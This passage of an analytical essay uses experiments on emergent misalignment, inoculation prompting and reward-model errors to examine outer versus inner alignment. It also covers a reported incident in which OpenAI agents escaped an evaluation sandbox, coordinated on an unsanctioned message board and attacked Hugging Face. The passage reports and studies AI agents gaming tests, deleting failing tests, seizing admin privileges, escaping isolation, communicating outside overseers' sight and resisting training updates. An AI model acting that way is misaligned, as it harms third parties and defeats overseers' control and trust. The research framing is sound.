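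If only the finished program counts as output, the feedback was perfect on the outputs reading, and the failure is inner. On the reasons reading, the failure is outer, at least to the extent that it came from the examples with suspect reasoning. But the model also wrote the reasoning, and training made that text more likely along with the program. Anyone who counts the reasoning as part of the output can call the feedback bad without appealing to hidden motives. The two readings therefore give different labels only if the written reasoning is not counted as output.

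The failure is also inner under Wentworth's definition. A model that perfectly imitated the training data would never game these problems, so the trained model must have learned the data imperfectly. One reader expected much longer training on the same examples to reduce gaming below its original level, which would fit that diagnosis. Azarbal and colleagues distinguish the result from goal misgeneralization because their training data determined the right behaviour on the test problems. A commenter on the experiment replied that training and testing still differed, since the filter removed gaming answers only from training.

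Among other OpenAI models, the same 146 examples increased gaming in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed often to begin with. In every model, leaving out the prompt led to more gaming than keeping it. This suggests that subliminal learning, in which a model passes on traits through hidden signals in its text, isn't the only cause of the effect, since it should work mainly between copies of the same model. The same feedback can therefore make one model worse and another better, which neither reading of "good feedback" accounts for.

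The experiment shows that checking final answers can miss something that affects behaviour, so it supports paying attention to reasons. But it doesn't show that better feedback on the reasoning would have fixed this, because nobody trained a comparison model on the answers alone or on examples without the suspect passages. The team predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40 percent in GPT-4o-mini and by 70 percent in the other models. Most of the reasoning looked harmless. Of ten randomly sampled passages, the team judged two very suspicious and one borderline. The experiment covered only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the team thinks this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models game their tasks today.

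### Written reasons and real ones

Turner took the result as support for his existing view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A commenter distinguished this from the weaker claim that training on successful written reasoning makes the model more likely to write such reasoning again. The experiment supports the weaker claim, but the stronger one is less certain because training changes the network in whatever way most easily reproduces the text, which may not involve the computation that first produced it.

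If feedback must reward good reasons, overseers usually have only what a model writes about its reasons to judge by. They could reward reasoning that looks good, but many alignment researchers avoid this because the model might learn to score better by hiding its bad reasons instead of giving them up.

Rewards for final answers may cause a similar problem in ordinary training. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines language models that reach correct answers on science benchmarks by guessing and checking instead of deriving them. It conjectures that reinforcement learning encourages this when the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the expected one, since the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by search. Such feedback would be good if it only had to reward good outputs, but bad if it had to reward good reasons. The suggested remedy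 is to penalize guessing and checking as well as wrong answers, but the conjecture still needs to be tested in a controlled training experiment.

### Changing the prompt instead of the feedback

Azarbal's team had made gaming worse by training on a more innocent prompt than the one that produced the answers. A follow-up by Azarbal and others, *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming without modifying the specification*, found that the opposite change can reduce gaming in reinforcement learning, as Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report in *Inoculation Prompting*. The training prompt instructs the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit.

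Tan and colleagues demonstrated the idea by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on ready-made solutions to maths problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always spoke Spanish, the model answered in English once they removed the prompt for testing, but it often still used capitals. Their explanation is that the prompt had already made Spanish likely, so training had little left to change.

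Suppose a model games 10 percent of tasks normally and 80 percent when a prompt permits it, and training pushes the rate to 90 percent. Training without the prompt raises gaming by 80 points, while training with it raises gaming by only 10. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical model with a factor k for how far such a change carries over to other prompts. If k is 1, the full 10-point increase carries over to normal use, so the model trained with the prompt would game 20 percent of tasks there instead of 90.

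A reward that favours gaming is bad on both readings, so the failure is outer either way. Yet engineers can reduce it without changing the reward, by changing the prompt to permit gaming. One could object that the new prompt does correct the feedback, because a gamed answer is a good response to a request that permits gaming. In that case, the engineers have changed the request to fit the reward. Both descriptions are accurate, and the experiments give no reason to prefer the reasons reading here, since the outputs reading can account for the same change.

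### Insecure code for a class

The best-known experiment of this kind also kept the outputs the same and changed the request. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, when asked questions unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

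Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users explicitly ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The team suggested that a teacher's request explains the insecure code without malicious intent, whereas the original data offered no innocent explanation.

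The outputs reading already distinguishes the two datasets, because insecure code is a bad answer for someone who wants a safe program and a good answer for a teacher who needs a vulnerable one. The result therefore doesn't prove that feedback must reward good reasons. If the designers wanted a helpful assistant, the original data was bad feedback on both readings and the failure is outer, while the teaching data was good feedback on the outputs reading and, as far as anyone can tell, on the reasons reading too.

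Later tests found that the teaching data was less harmless than it had seemed. Tan and colleagues showed that models trained on it still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. These models also gave misaligned answers to a small fraction of general questions when a system prompt mentioned a class on cybersecurity. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data with seven random seeds and asked each model eight open-ended questions 100 times. Misalignment was near zero when the questions were asked normally, but averaged 7.1 percent when they were placed inside a prompt that resembled the teaching requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. In GPT-4o, misalignment was only 0.3 percent with the added prompt, so the result depends on the model.

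If the teaching data contained good outputs with good reasons, the GPT-4.1 result is an inner failure on both readings. Such a failure can occur even when feedback passes the stricter test. The feedback may not have passed it here, since the data gave the model an innocent reason for writing insecure code but couldn't ensure that the model learned that reason.

The same difficulty is clearer with a dataset of harmless opinions. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also produced some broad misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. On the outputs reading, the failure is inner because the answers were harmless, unless the designers object to odd tastes. On the reasons reading, it isn't clear whose reasons count, because another language model wrote the answers on request and the model in training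 only learned to reproduce them. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model associated the answers with malign intent, since adding a training prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the misalignment. But associating reasons with another model's answers is different from having reasons for choosing its own. Shah's reasons reading therefore fits reinforcement learning, where the model produces the behaviour that earns the reward, better than it fits fine-tuning on ready-made answers.

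Such prompts have limits too. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the same "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including one that told them to be truth-seeking. In other experiments, the problem was smaller but still present when a model trained on its own answers or on data that included reasoning. These variants are closer to production training, where Anthropic has used similar prompts to limit the misalignment that can follow gaming.

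### How much bad feedback makes a failure outer

Researchers disagree about why narrow fine-tuning has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but that the competing explanations are hard to compare because they rest on different data and training set-ups. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one explanation, that a broadly misaligned model is a more stable and lower-loss solution than one that misbehaves only in the narrow task. If so, inductive bias contributes a good deal to a failure that counts as outer under Shah's test because the fine-tuning data was bad.

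Shah asked how many pieces of bad feedback it takes to make a mixed failure an outer one. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues bear on this question. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. When they asked general questions normally, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent in GPT-4o and 2.1 percent in GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data. They then added a system prompt that asked for answers formatted like code.

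| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment appeared in this format even with 5 percent insecure code. The average rate rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The results give no reason to pick any particular share as the point where failures start to count as outer. The test prompt affected the rate far more than the amount of bad feedback did, and a developer who asked only the standard questions would have found almost no failures to classify.

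## Applying the split to the stages of training a language model

The insecure-code experiments fine-tuned each model on one small dataset, so it was clear which feedback was in question. A commercial language model goes through several training stages, each with its own specification and data.

| Stage | Specification | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Loss for predicting the next piece of text | Web pages, books and code |
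| Training a reward model | Raters' choices between answers | Prompts with pairs of answers |
| Training against the reward model | The reward model's score, less a penalty for leaving the starting model | Prompts, and answers the model writes |
| Training on checkable tasks | Automatic tests | Tasks, and the model's attempts |
| Training on written principles | Another model's grades | Prompts, and answers the model writes |

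Developers combine these stages in different ways and may repeat some of them.

### Pretraining and the goal nobody wants

In pretraining, a network reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}; θ)

The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The training text supplies the right answers, so it is part of the specification as well as the data.

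Designers want low loss because a network that predicts text well must have learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but they don't want the network to pursue low loss as a goal. The difference doesn't matter during pretraining, when the text is fixed and the only way to lower the loss is to predict better. But a deployed chatbot reads its own output and the user's replies to it. A system that pursued low prediction error there could steer every conversation towards repeating one phrase, because repetition is easy to predict.

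Pretraining therefore fits poorly with Hubinger's later definitions, which Turner quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. A loss is outer aligned if a model that optimizes for it would be desirable, and inner alignment means having good grounds to expect that training will produce such a model. The pretraining loss is not outer aligned in this sense, so inner alignment would be undesirable, since the designers are relying on the network not to adopt the loss as its goal. Turner also quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who mostly uses the terms for two steps that nobody attempts when pretraining a language model: finding an objective that captures what people want, then building a system that has internalized it.

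The behavioural definitions also can't be applied until someone specifies what the network is for. A perfect predictor given the start of a forum post recommending a dangerous diet will continue with more dangerous advice, because such posts do. That is correct behaviour if the designers wanted a predictor. If they wanted an assistant, the loss was wrong, but they knew that and planned the later stages of training to deal with it.

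It is also unclear whether a pretrained network has goals to classify. Ngo's goal-based definition requires some internal estimate of how good different outcomes are, and in *Outer vs inner misalignment* he said that nobody knew whether GPT-3 makes such estimates for conversations. He called it an important open question how far the inner alignment problem arises outside reinforcement learning.

### From raters' choices to a reward model

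To turn the predictor into an assistant, developers often train a reward model on human comparisons. Raters see two answers, a and b, to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to the choices through the formula

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

The developers then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The result can differ from what they want in three ways. The raters' choices may not reflect the judgement the developers intended, the reward model's scores may not reflect the raters' choices, and the assistant may not behave in the way the scores reward. Each of these failures can occur without the other two.

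Suppose raters compare answers from an early version of the assistant that rarely cites sources, and all of its citations are real. The reward model learns to score answers with citations more highly. Later, while the assistant is being trained against the reward model, it starts to invent citations. The reward model scores these answers highly, so training makes the assistant invent citations more often.

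Suppose raters label every answer correctly, but the reward model trained on their labels gives high scores to invented citations, and the assistant learns to invent them. The reward model failed to generalize, because it misjudged answers unlike any it had seen. In the assistant's training, where the reward model's scores are the specification, the same error counts as a wrong specification. Whether the failure of the whole process is inner or outer depends on whether the specification is the reward model or the raters' choices. If it is the raters' choices, the failure is inner, since no rater ever approved an invented citation.

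The obvious fix is to show raters some answers with invented citations and retrain the reward model on their choices. This broadens the reward model's training data and corrects the reward used to train the language model in the next stage. An engineer therefore has to specify which stage she means before she can compare a run that changes only the data with one that changes only the reward.

Training makes highly scored answers more common, so it moves the assistant towards answers that the reward model overrates. Turner warns that an agent which cares about its evaluations will search for errors that make them too high. The assistant needn't care about its scores for training to have this effect, because the learning algorithm reinforces overrated answers anyway.

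A reward model can also be wrong even when most raters are right about every comparison, because the formula turns the level of agreement into the size of the reward. If 95 percent of raters prefer a tidy program to an untidy one, the difference in score is log(95/5), or about 2.9. If only 60 percent prefer a secure program to one with a subtle hole, because the rest miss the hole, the difference is log(60/40), or about 0.4. Assuming the two effects add, a tidy program with a hole outscores an untidy secure one by about 2.5. The error comes from the wrong choices of the 40 percent and from a formula that treats easily noticed qualities as important, not from bad generalization, since the reward model has fitted its labels perfectly.

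### The penalty for leaving the starting model

When developers train the assistant against the reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. This limits how far training can exploit the reward model's errors. Let x be a prompt, y an answer, π₀ the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. The objective is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

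where the average is over prompts and over the answers that π gives. The policy that maximizes it is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective. For each prompt, J equals β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to π*. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are the same.

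The best policy therefore reweights the starting model's answers and leaves some probability on all of them, so it doesn't always give the answer with the highest reward. Suppose the starting model gives a sound answer 90 percent of the time and one with invented citations 10 percent of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the sound answer 1 and the other 2.

| Strength of the penalty, β | Invented citations under the optimal policy |
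|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| No penalty | 100% |

Most definitions of outer alignment concern policies that are optimal under the reward. Here, a policy that is optimal under the reward alone would invent citations every time, while a policy that is optimal under the objective that the algorithm maximizes may give sound answers more than three quarters of the time.

The reverse case is harder to classify. Suppose the reward model correctly gives 2 to the sound answer and 1 to the one with invented citations, but the starting model invents citations 90 percent of the time. Even with perfect optimization and only familiar prompts, the optimal policy with β at 1 still invents them 77 percent of the time. If the specification is only the reward, the assistant falls short of it, which looks like an inner failure. If the specification includes the penalty, the assistant's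 behaviour is optimal under the specification, and the failure is outer. Counting the penalty seems better, because the designers chose β and the algorithm optimizes the whole expression. But then the specification also includes the starting model, with every habit it has from earlier stages.

### Automatic tests

Rewards from a program seem like the easiest case, since anyone can run the program on a new answer and see what reward it gives. Some failures at this stage have a clear label. A technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent was allowed to send inputs to the hidden library and compare outputs. It found a flaw that gave it access to the library itself, copied the code into its submission and received a positive reward. Because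 the training reward was wrong about this very behaviour, the failure counts as outer under all four definitions based on where the reward must be correct.

In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site so that the post's "updated" time showed a particular moment. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to gain full control of the machine, and changed the time directly. It was rewarded, and one can blame either the grader, which checked the result but not the method, or the data, which included a task with no legitimate solution.

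Even a small share of broken tasks can teach an agent to use workarounds. If 5 percent of the tasks can't be solved as intended and the grader checks only results, an honest attempt at one of them earns nothing, so any reward the agent gets on these tasks is for a workaround, even if it rarely tries one. Either removing the broken tasks or changing the grader to detect workarounds would be enough to eliminate this reward. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty tasks, but that unstable infrastructure and the scale of training make it hard to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended.

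The company adds that the boundary is hard to draw because users would often want a capable agent to take a hidden shortcut. This is a problem for every version of the split, because a reward can match or fail to match the designers' intentions only where they have intentions, and for many shortcuts they may not have decided what they want.

### Another model as the grader

Tests can't measure qualities such as tact or honesty, so developers also have a language model grade answers against written principles. The specification could then be the principles, the grades, or both. Suppose a principle forbids revealing private information, and the assistant describes the route from a station to someone's front door. The grader approves the answer because it doesn't recognize the directions as an address, even though the principle was adequate. Since the assistant learns only from the grade, this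 is an outer failure in the assistant's training, but rewriting the principle may not help if the grader can't reliably recognize disguised addresses. The grader is itself a trained model and may have failed to generalize from its own training.

Principles can also conflict. If one favors full answers and another favors caution, the text may not determine which of two answers is better, so the ranking depends on the grader's habits. An engineer can detect some of these cases by having several graders, or several people, apply the same text to the same answers. Where they disagree, what training rewards depends on which grader the developers used.

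A grader that reads the assistant's answer can also be influenced by it. OpenAI lists persuading a language-model grader among the known forms of reward hacking. This resembles the bribed programmers, since the answer changes the judgement of the grader assessing it. A simple check is to remove the persuasive passage, leave the substance unchanged, and grade the answer again. If the grade falls, the grader was rewarding the persuasion.

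### Stages that teach different things

Later stages of training often correct earlier ones, and sometimes contradict them. For example, raters may have preferred confident answers, while the written principles used afterwards require the assistant to admit doubt. If the finished assistant overstates its confidence about medicine, it is doing what the raters rewarded and failing to follow the principles. An engineer who is told that this is outer or inner misalignment also needs to know which stage the label refers to.

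Developers can often find out when a behaviour appeared by testing copies of the model saved during training. If the saved copies give overconfident medical answers 2 percent of the time after pretraining, 30 percent after training against the reward model and 25 percent at the end, the second stage is the one to examine. This takes much less compute than retraining but shows less. Developers can't tell from the copies whether the reward model created the habit alone or a tendency from pretraining needed only slight reinforcement. The test questions also need to include prompts that resemble the training data, since Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour on such prompts that did not appear on ordinary questions.

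### Rewarded gaming and the wider misbehaviour that follows

Training on insecure code made some models misbehave on unrelated questions, and rewarding a model for gaming its tasks in reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a model learned to game coding tasks of the kind used in real training, and then began to misbehave in other ways. Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable reduced this other misbehaviour.

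*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) later found a similar pattern. Misalignment clearly increased around the time a run began to game its rewards, and runs that never learned to game showed no such increase. This is only a correlation, and the runs that learned to game may have differed in other ways. Comparing prompts gives stronger evidence. Models whose training prompts presented gaming as aligned behaviour scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never gamed.

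An example with invented figures shows how each definition applies to this pattern. A coding assistant trains on 10,000 tasks, 200 of which have tests it can game. Engineers measure how often it games such tests and how often it lies to users in ordinary conversations, which have no tests.

| Training run | Games the tests | Lies to users |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests, ordinary prompt | 80% | 20% |
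| Faulty tests, prompt that permits gaming | 80% | 4% |
| Repaired tests, ordinary prompt | 1% | 1% |

The gaming is outer misalignment on every definition that compares behaviour with reward. The lying gets a different treatment from each.

| Definition | Label for the lying |
|---|---|
| Training-only | Unclear: the reward was wrong in training, but about gaming |
| Unlimited-data | Unclear: the reward is faulty, but it may not be to blame for the lying |
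| Transfer | Outer |
| Re-scoring | None: the tests give no score to a conversation |
| Causal | Outer, with a large contribution from generalization |

Under the transfer definition, this case is an outer failure because a policy that games the tests and lies elsewhere gets as much reward in training as one that only games the tests. The classification would be the same if training had produced the second policy and the assistant had lied to nobody. Under the 2019 definitions, the lying can be an inner failure only if the assistant searches for actions that serve an internal objective, and the table contains no evidence about whether it does.

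The causal definition gives the most useful answer. Repairing 2 percent of the tasks removes nearly all the lying, which is close to Ngo's clearest kind of outer failure, where a few easily corrected rewards have a large effect. But in the second run, the assistant gamed the same faulty tests just as often and lied much less. So the rewards for gaming were not enough to produce the lying. The assistant also had to generalize from gaming to lying, and the prompt affected how it did so. As with the assistant that claimed to have run its code, two different repairs each remove most of the failure, so the figures don't identify a single root cause. Repairing the tests is still the better option if the engineers can do it, because changing the prompt leaves the gaming in place.

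It is less clear why the prompt works. One explanation is that a model that regards gaming as permitted has no reason to learn that it is the sort of model that breaks rules. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this by training a model on synthetic documents written to make it believe that gaming is compatible with good behaviour. The trained model expressed this belief far more than the original model did, even under hostile prompts and in debate, and it described its own gamed answers more favourably. But the training did not protect it from the wider misalignment. Either a model's statements about gaming are a poor guide to whatever controls the generalization, or the prompt works in some other way. This is discouraging for anyone who thinks good feedback must reward good reasons, because even consistently stated innocent reasons did not predict innocent behaviour.

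### Training that continues in deployment

The definitions mostly assume that training ends before deployment begins. But a company could update its coding assistant every night, using that day's user approvals. Suppose the assistant starts deleting failing tests on Monday so that the rest pass. Many users approve the work without noticing.

Shah and colleagues analysed their tree-chopping agent by choosing a moment and treating everything before it as training. For the deleted tests, the label depends on the moment chosen. If the cut-off is Sunday night, the feedback contains no deletions and the failure is inner. If it is Friday night, the feedback contains several days of approved deletions and the failure is outer. A cut-off just before the first deletion helps explain how the habit began, while a later one helps explain why it lasted. An incident report that labels the failure should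 therefore also state the cut-off date.

Ngo's third framing in *Outer vs inner misalignment* depends on how easily further feedback could change the policy's goals. Very capable systems may learn from few examples, so that a little feedback would stop the misbehaviour. A bad outcome would then be mainly due to the rewards chosen during deployment, which Ngo calls an online outer alignment failure. Alternatively, the goals may resist change. A penalized system may learn only that people tend to catch this kind of misbehaviour, and continue it where people are unlikely to catch it. Ngo points out that humans also learn quickly, yet keep some goals despite considerable punishment.

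If the system's goals resist change, the rewards during deployment are not mainly responsible for the failure, and we have to look at earlier training. If the goals were easier to change early in training, and better rewards at that point would have prevented the failure, it is an outer alignment failure in the older sense. If no rewards could easily have overcome the system's inductive bias, it is an inner alignment failure. One reader of Ngo's post thought feedback would hardly matter by the time a system was plotting its escape, because the system could sabotage its own training to cancel the updates.

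Feedback must work faster when the system can do serious damage faster. Ngo takes this point from Christiano, who separates low-stakes settings from high-stakes ones. In a low-stakes setting, a catastrophe takes many bad actions, so there is time to notice them and retrain. In a high-stakes setting, a handful of actions can cause one, for instance by quickly disabling human control over the system's training.

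Suppose the coding assistant does 10,000 tasks a day and deletes tests in 1 percent of them, and that good feedback brings the rate steadily down to zero over 20 nights. It deletes tests about 1,000 times before it stops. If a programmer loses an hour to each deletion, the company loses 1,000 hours, but the feedback has still worked. If one deletion in a hundred also destroys records that have no backup, the assistant learns just as fast, but the company suffers about ten losses that no later feedback can reverse.

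In a low-stakes setting, a model may generalize badly and still be safe enough if it keeps getting good feedback, so safety depends mostly on outer alignment. In a high-stakes setting, the model has to behave well before anyone has corrected it, so its generalization matters from the start. Ngo ties his online outer failures to low-stakes settings for this reason. But he expects the version based on how resistant goals are to change to be easier to use, because judging the stakes requires predicting how AI systems will affect the wider world. He finds the version based on stakes more helpful when evaluators want to monitor a system and shut it down if necessary.

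### What is known about the cause of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, the flag. Agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI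 had not meant to release.

OpenAI's researchers reviewed the model's written reasoning from a training run that helped produce the model, and found that attempts to probe the environment beyond the permitted limits had become more common during the run. Training had rewarded some of these attempts, such as the changed timestamp. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to the model's use of similar techniques in the evaluation. If so, the incident is partly an outer alignment failure under the training-only definition, although attacking another company's servers goes well beyond OpenAI's published examples of rewarded behaviour.

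OpenAI believes that the unauthorized communication began differently, as generalization from training some models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, an agent left a note in shared infrastructure instead, and other agents found it and inferred that they could collaborate. According to OpenAI's technical report, training then reinforced this. Over the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized messages stayed fairly flat, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. So the same habit is an inner failure if the cut-off comes before the first rewarded message and an outer failure if it comes after. The agents also changed their own training data, because the notes they left became part of the situations that other agents met.

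The third factor is the tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is better evidence of what triggered the behaviour than of how training produced it. But the training runs had also contained unintentionally impossible tasks, such as a spreadsheet exercise that depended on files the agent couldn't reach.

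The agents worked out early on how to calculate the flags without attacking the programs. They kept going because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and check that they had used the intended vulnerability. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and that OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such check. An agent could have scored full marks without the attack by submitting the calculated flag. The cheating looks like an outer alignment failure if we re-score it with OpenAI's scorer, which gives it a high reward, but like an inner one if we score it by the instructions, which said that other approaches would fail and so give it nothing. Neither standard is the reward from the model's own training.

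The agents' reasoning doesn't establish a single learned goal either. They wrote a great deal about passing the evaluation, but some ruined their chances on their own tasks to gather information for the other agents. Many also acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their task. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action alone doesn't establish misalignment, and that closer investigation has often turned up a benign explanation. The written acknowledgements make an innocent misunderstanding less likely here, but they don't show which part of training is responsible.

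OpenAI's researchers found the trend within a training run, using monitors they had improved in hindsight. More capable agents would probably find more weaknesses whether or not anyone had rewarded them for it, so a rising rate doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from that of growing skill. Neither account describes a comparison run without the rewarded probing. OpenAI did find that its production system prompt and surrounding software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but that experiment didn't vary the training.

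METR can't fill the gap, because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the investigators couldn't run it, and OpenAI removed some details of that model's training from the published text. One researcher suggested to METR that training in collaboration could explain why agents followed one another's requests, but that question was also out of scope. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

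METR had already said that a search for root causes would need outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and search the training data for similar incidents, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. In this case, the natural candidates are the episodes that rewarded probing and the training with the collaboration tool, removed first separately and then together. OpenAI is instead making wider use of graders that assess how an agent completed its task, and is building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions. Making both changes at once is sensible for a company that wants safer models soon, but if the next models behave better, we won't be able to tell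 from the improvement which of the original faults mattered more.

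## Deciding whether to plan alignment work around the split

OpenAI could change its graders and its training environments together without deciding whether the Hugging Face incident was an outer or an inner failure. But researchers also use the two terms to divide the work of building an aligned system before anything goes wrong, and the split could be useful for that even if it's a poor way to classify failures.

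### A plan with two steps

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Paul Christiano doubted that anyone can look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. He mostly used the terms to describe a two-step plan of finding an objective that captures what people want and then building a system that pursues only that objective.

Christiano pictured the options as a tree. At the top are several approaches to alignment, any of which might work, and under each is a list of problems researchers would have to solve. Some of these lists divide into outer and inner problems and others don't. Even where a list does divide, he expected that the techniques that eventually solved the problems would not divide the same way. He still found outer alignment useful as a warm-up problem, in which a researcher assumes that no single decision can do much harm and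 asks what could still go wrong.

He also acknowledged an ambiguity in the plan. The objective in the first step ranks whole systems by how good it would be to deploy them, whereas a system that adopts an objective uses it to rank its own actions. The two rankings can differ. For example, the best coding assistant to deploy may be one that always asks before it deletes a file. But if deleting a particular file without asking would save time and do no harm, an assistant that ranks its actions one by one would do so. So even with a perfect ranking of systems, researchers would still have to work out what the system itself should pursue.

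Christiano preferred to divide the work by stakes, meaning whether a single decision could cause a catastrophe. That depends mainly on where people use the system, so researchers can make an assumption about the stakes without assuming anything about the algorithm. Assuming that an agent will internalize whatever objective it trains on is an assumption about the algorithm itself, and he compared it to a magical ingredient. Researchers who make this assumption may end up with designs that depend almost entirely on it.

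High stakes are also a problem for any plan that relies on good average performance. Christiano imagined a system that starts killing people in one of every quadrillion decisions. No realistic test would reveal this, but a billion copies each making a thousand decisions a day would reach a quadrillion in less than three years.

### Objectives that are safe to maximize

Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (December 2022) argued against the two-step plan. He thought most alignment proposals contained much of this plan, though he didn't claim it was Christiano's favourite. He denied that the objective must be safe for a powerful system to maximize, that the training reward must express this objective, and that the model must adopt it exactly and care about nothing else.

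Turner's main example is an AI system meant to make diamonds. Suppose its designers grade each plan by how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect it to produce. A system that adopted this objective would try to raise the person's estimate, not the number of diamonds, so a plan that fooled the person would score as well as one that worked. Turner was 95 percent confident that any such objective has inputs that score highly for reasons unrelated to its purpose, because there are so many possible plans and real tasks rarely have crisp definitions. The designers would then have to protect the grader from the system they were building. He would rather train a system whose decisions depend directly on diamonds.

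He pointed out that nobody has found an objective that is safe to maximize even for simple tasks, such as making diamonds or copying a strawberry. If the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, these tasks should have been much easier. That is some evidence that the difficulty comes from the grading approach, but it doesn't show that the alternative is easy, since nobody has shown how to make a highly capable system care about diamonds either.

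How safe the objective must be depends on how hard anything searches for high scores. Suppose a grader overrates one plan in a million by enough that it beats every correctly rated plan. A system that compares 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding an overrated one. With a million plans the chance is 63 percent, and with ten million it is almost certain. These odds are the same whether the system itself pursues high scores or an outside program picks the highest-scoring plan.

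Turner's proposal therefore avoids the problem only if training itself doesn't search this hard. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens what the policy did, so a grading error has no effect until the policy runs into it. But capable agents do run into such errors, as OpenAI found when an agent was rewarded for copying a hidden software library. Designers therefore need a grader that is right about the plans their agents will find, though perhaps not about every conceivable plan.

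Christiano accepted a weaker requirement of this kind when he commented on a draft of Turner's essay. He said the reward only has to track how good an action is closely enough that, in the states the agent can reach, the agent can't predict where the two differ. This requirement is easier to meet than being right everywhere, but it becomes harder as the agent improves, because a more capable agent can reach more states and predict more of the reward's errors.

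### Rewards that don't describe the goal

A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat helps the dog learn to stand, though it rewards something other than the trainer's goal. Turner used this example to support his view of reward as a chisel. He reported that Rohin Shah compares the usual view, that training produces whatever scores well, to Newtonian mechanics, and the chisel view to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with. Turner accepted the simpler view for chess, where a program can check who won.

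He also inferred that the reward matters little late in training, because an extremely capable system could secretly set its own learning rate to zero to avoid being changed, or choose its own rewards to change itself. He thought researchers should therefore concentrate on early and middle training, when a model's values are forming. Today's models don't control their own learning rates, and OpenAI's rewards for probing the environment may have affected the model behind the Hugging Face attack, so developers can't yet neglect later rewards.

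In the discussion of the essay, a reader argued that feedback must stay accurate as an agent meets new situations. He distinguished inputs that would never arise naturally from those that are missing from the training data but are to be expected in the world. An example of the first is a pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes the viewer into enjoying cruelty, and an example of the second is an agent that has hidden a diamond where the evaluator can't see it. A grader can ignore the flashing lights, but a real agent will keep producing situations like the hidden diamond. He thought systematic errors, such as rewarding the agent for fake diamonds, would gradually change what it valued.

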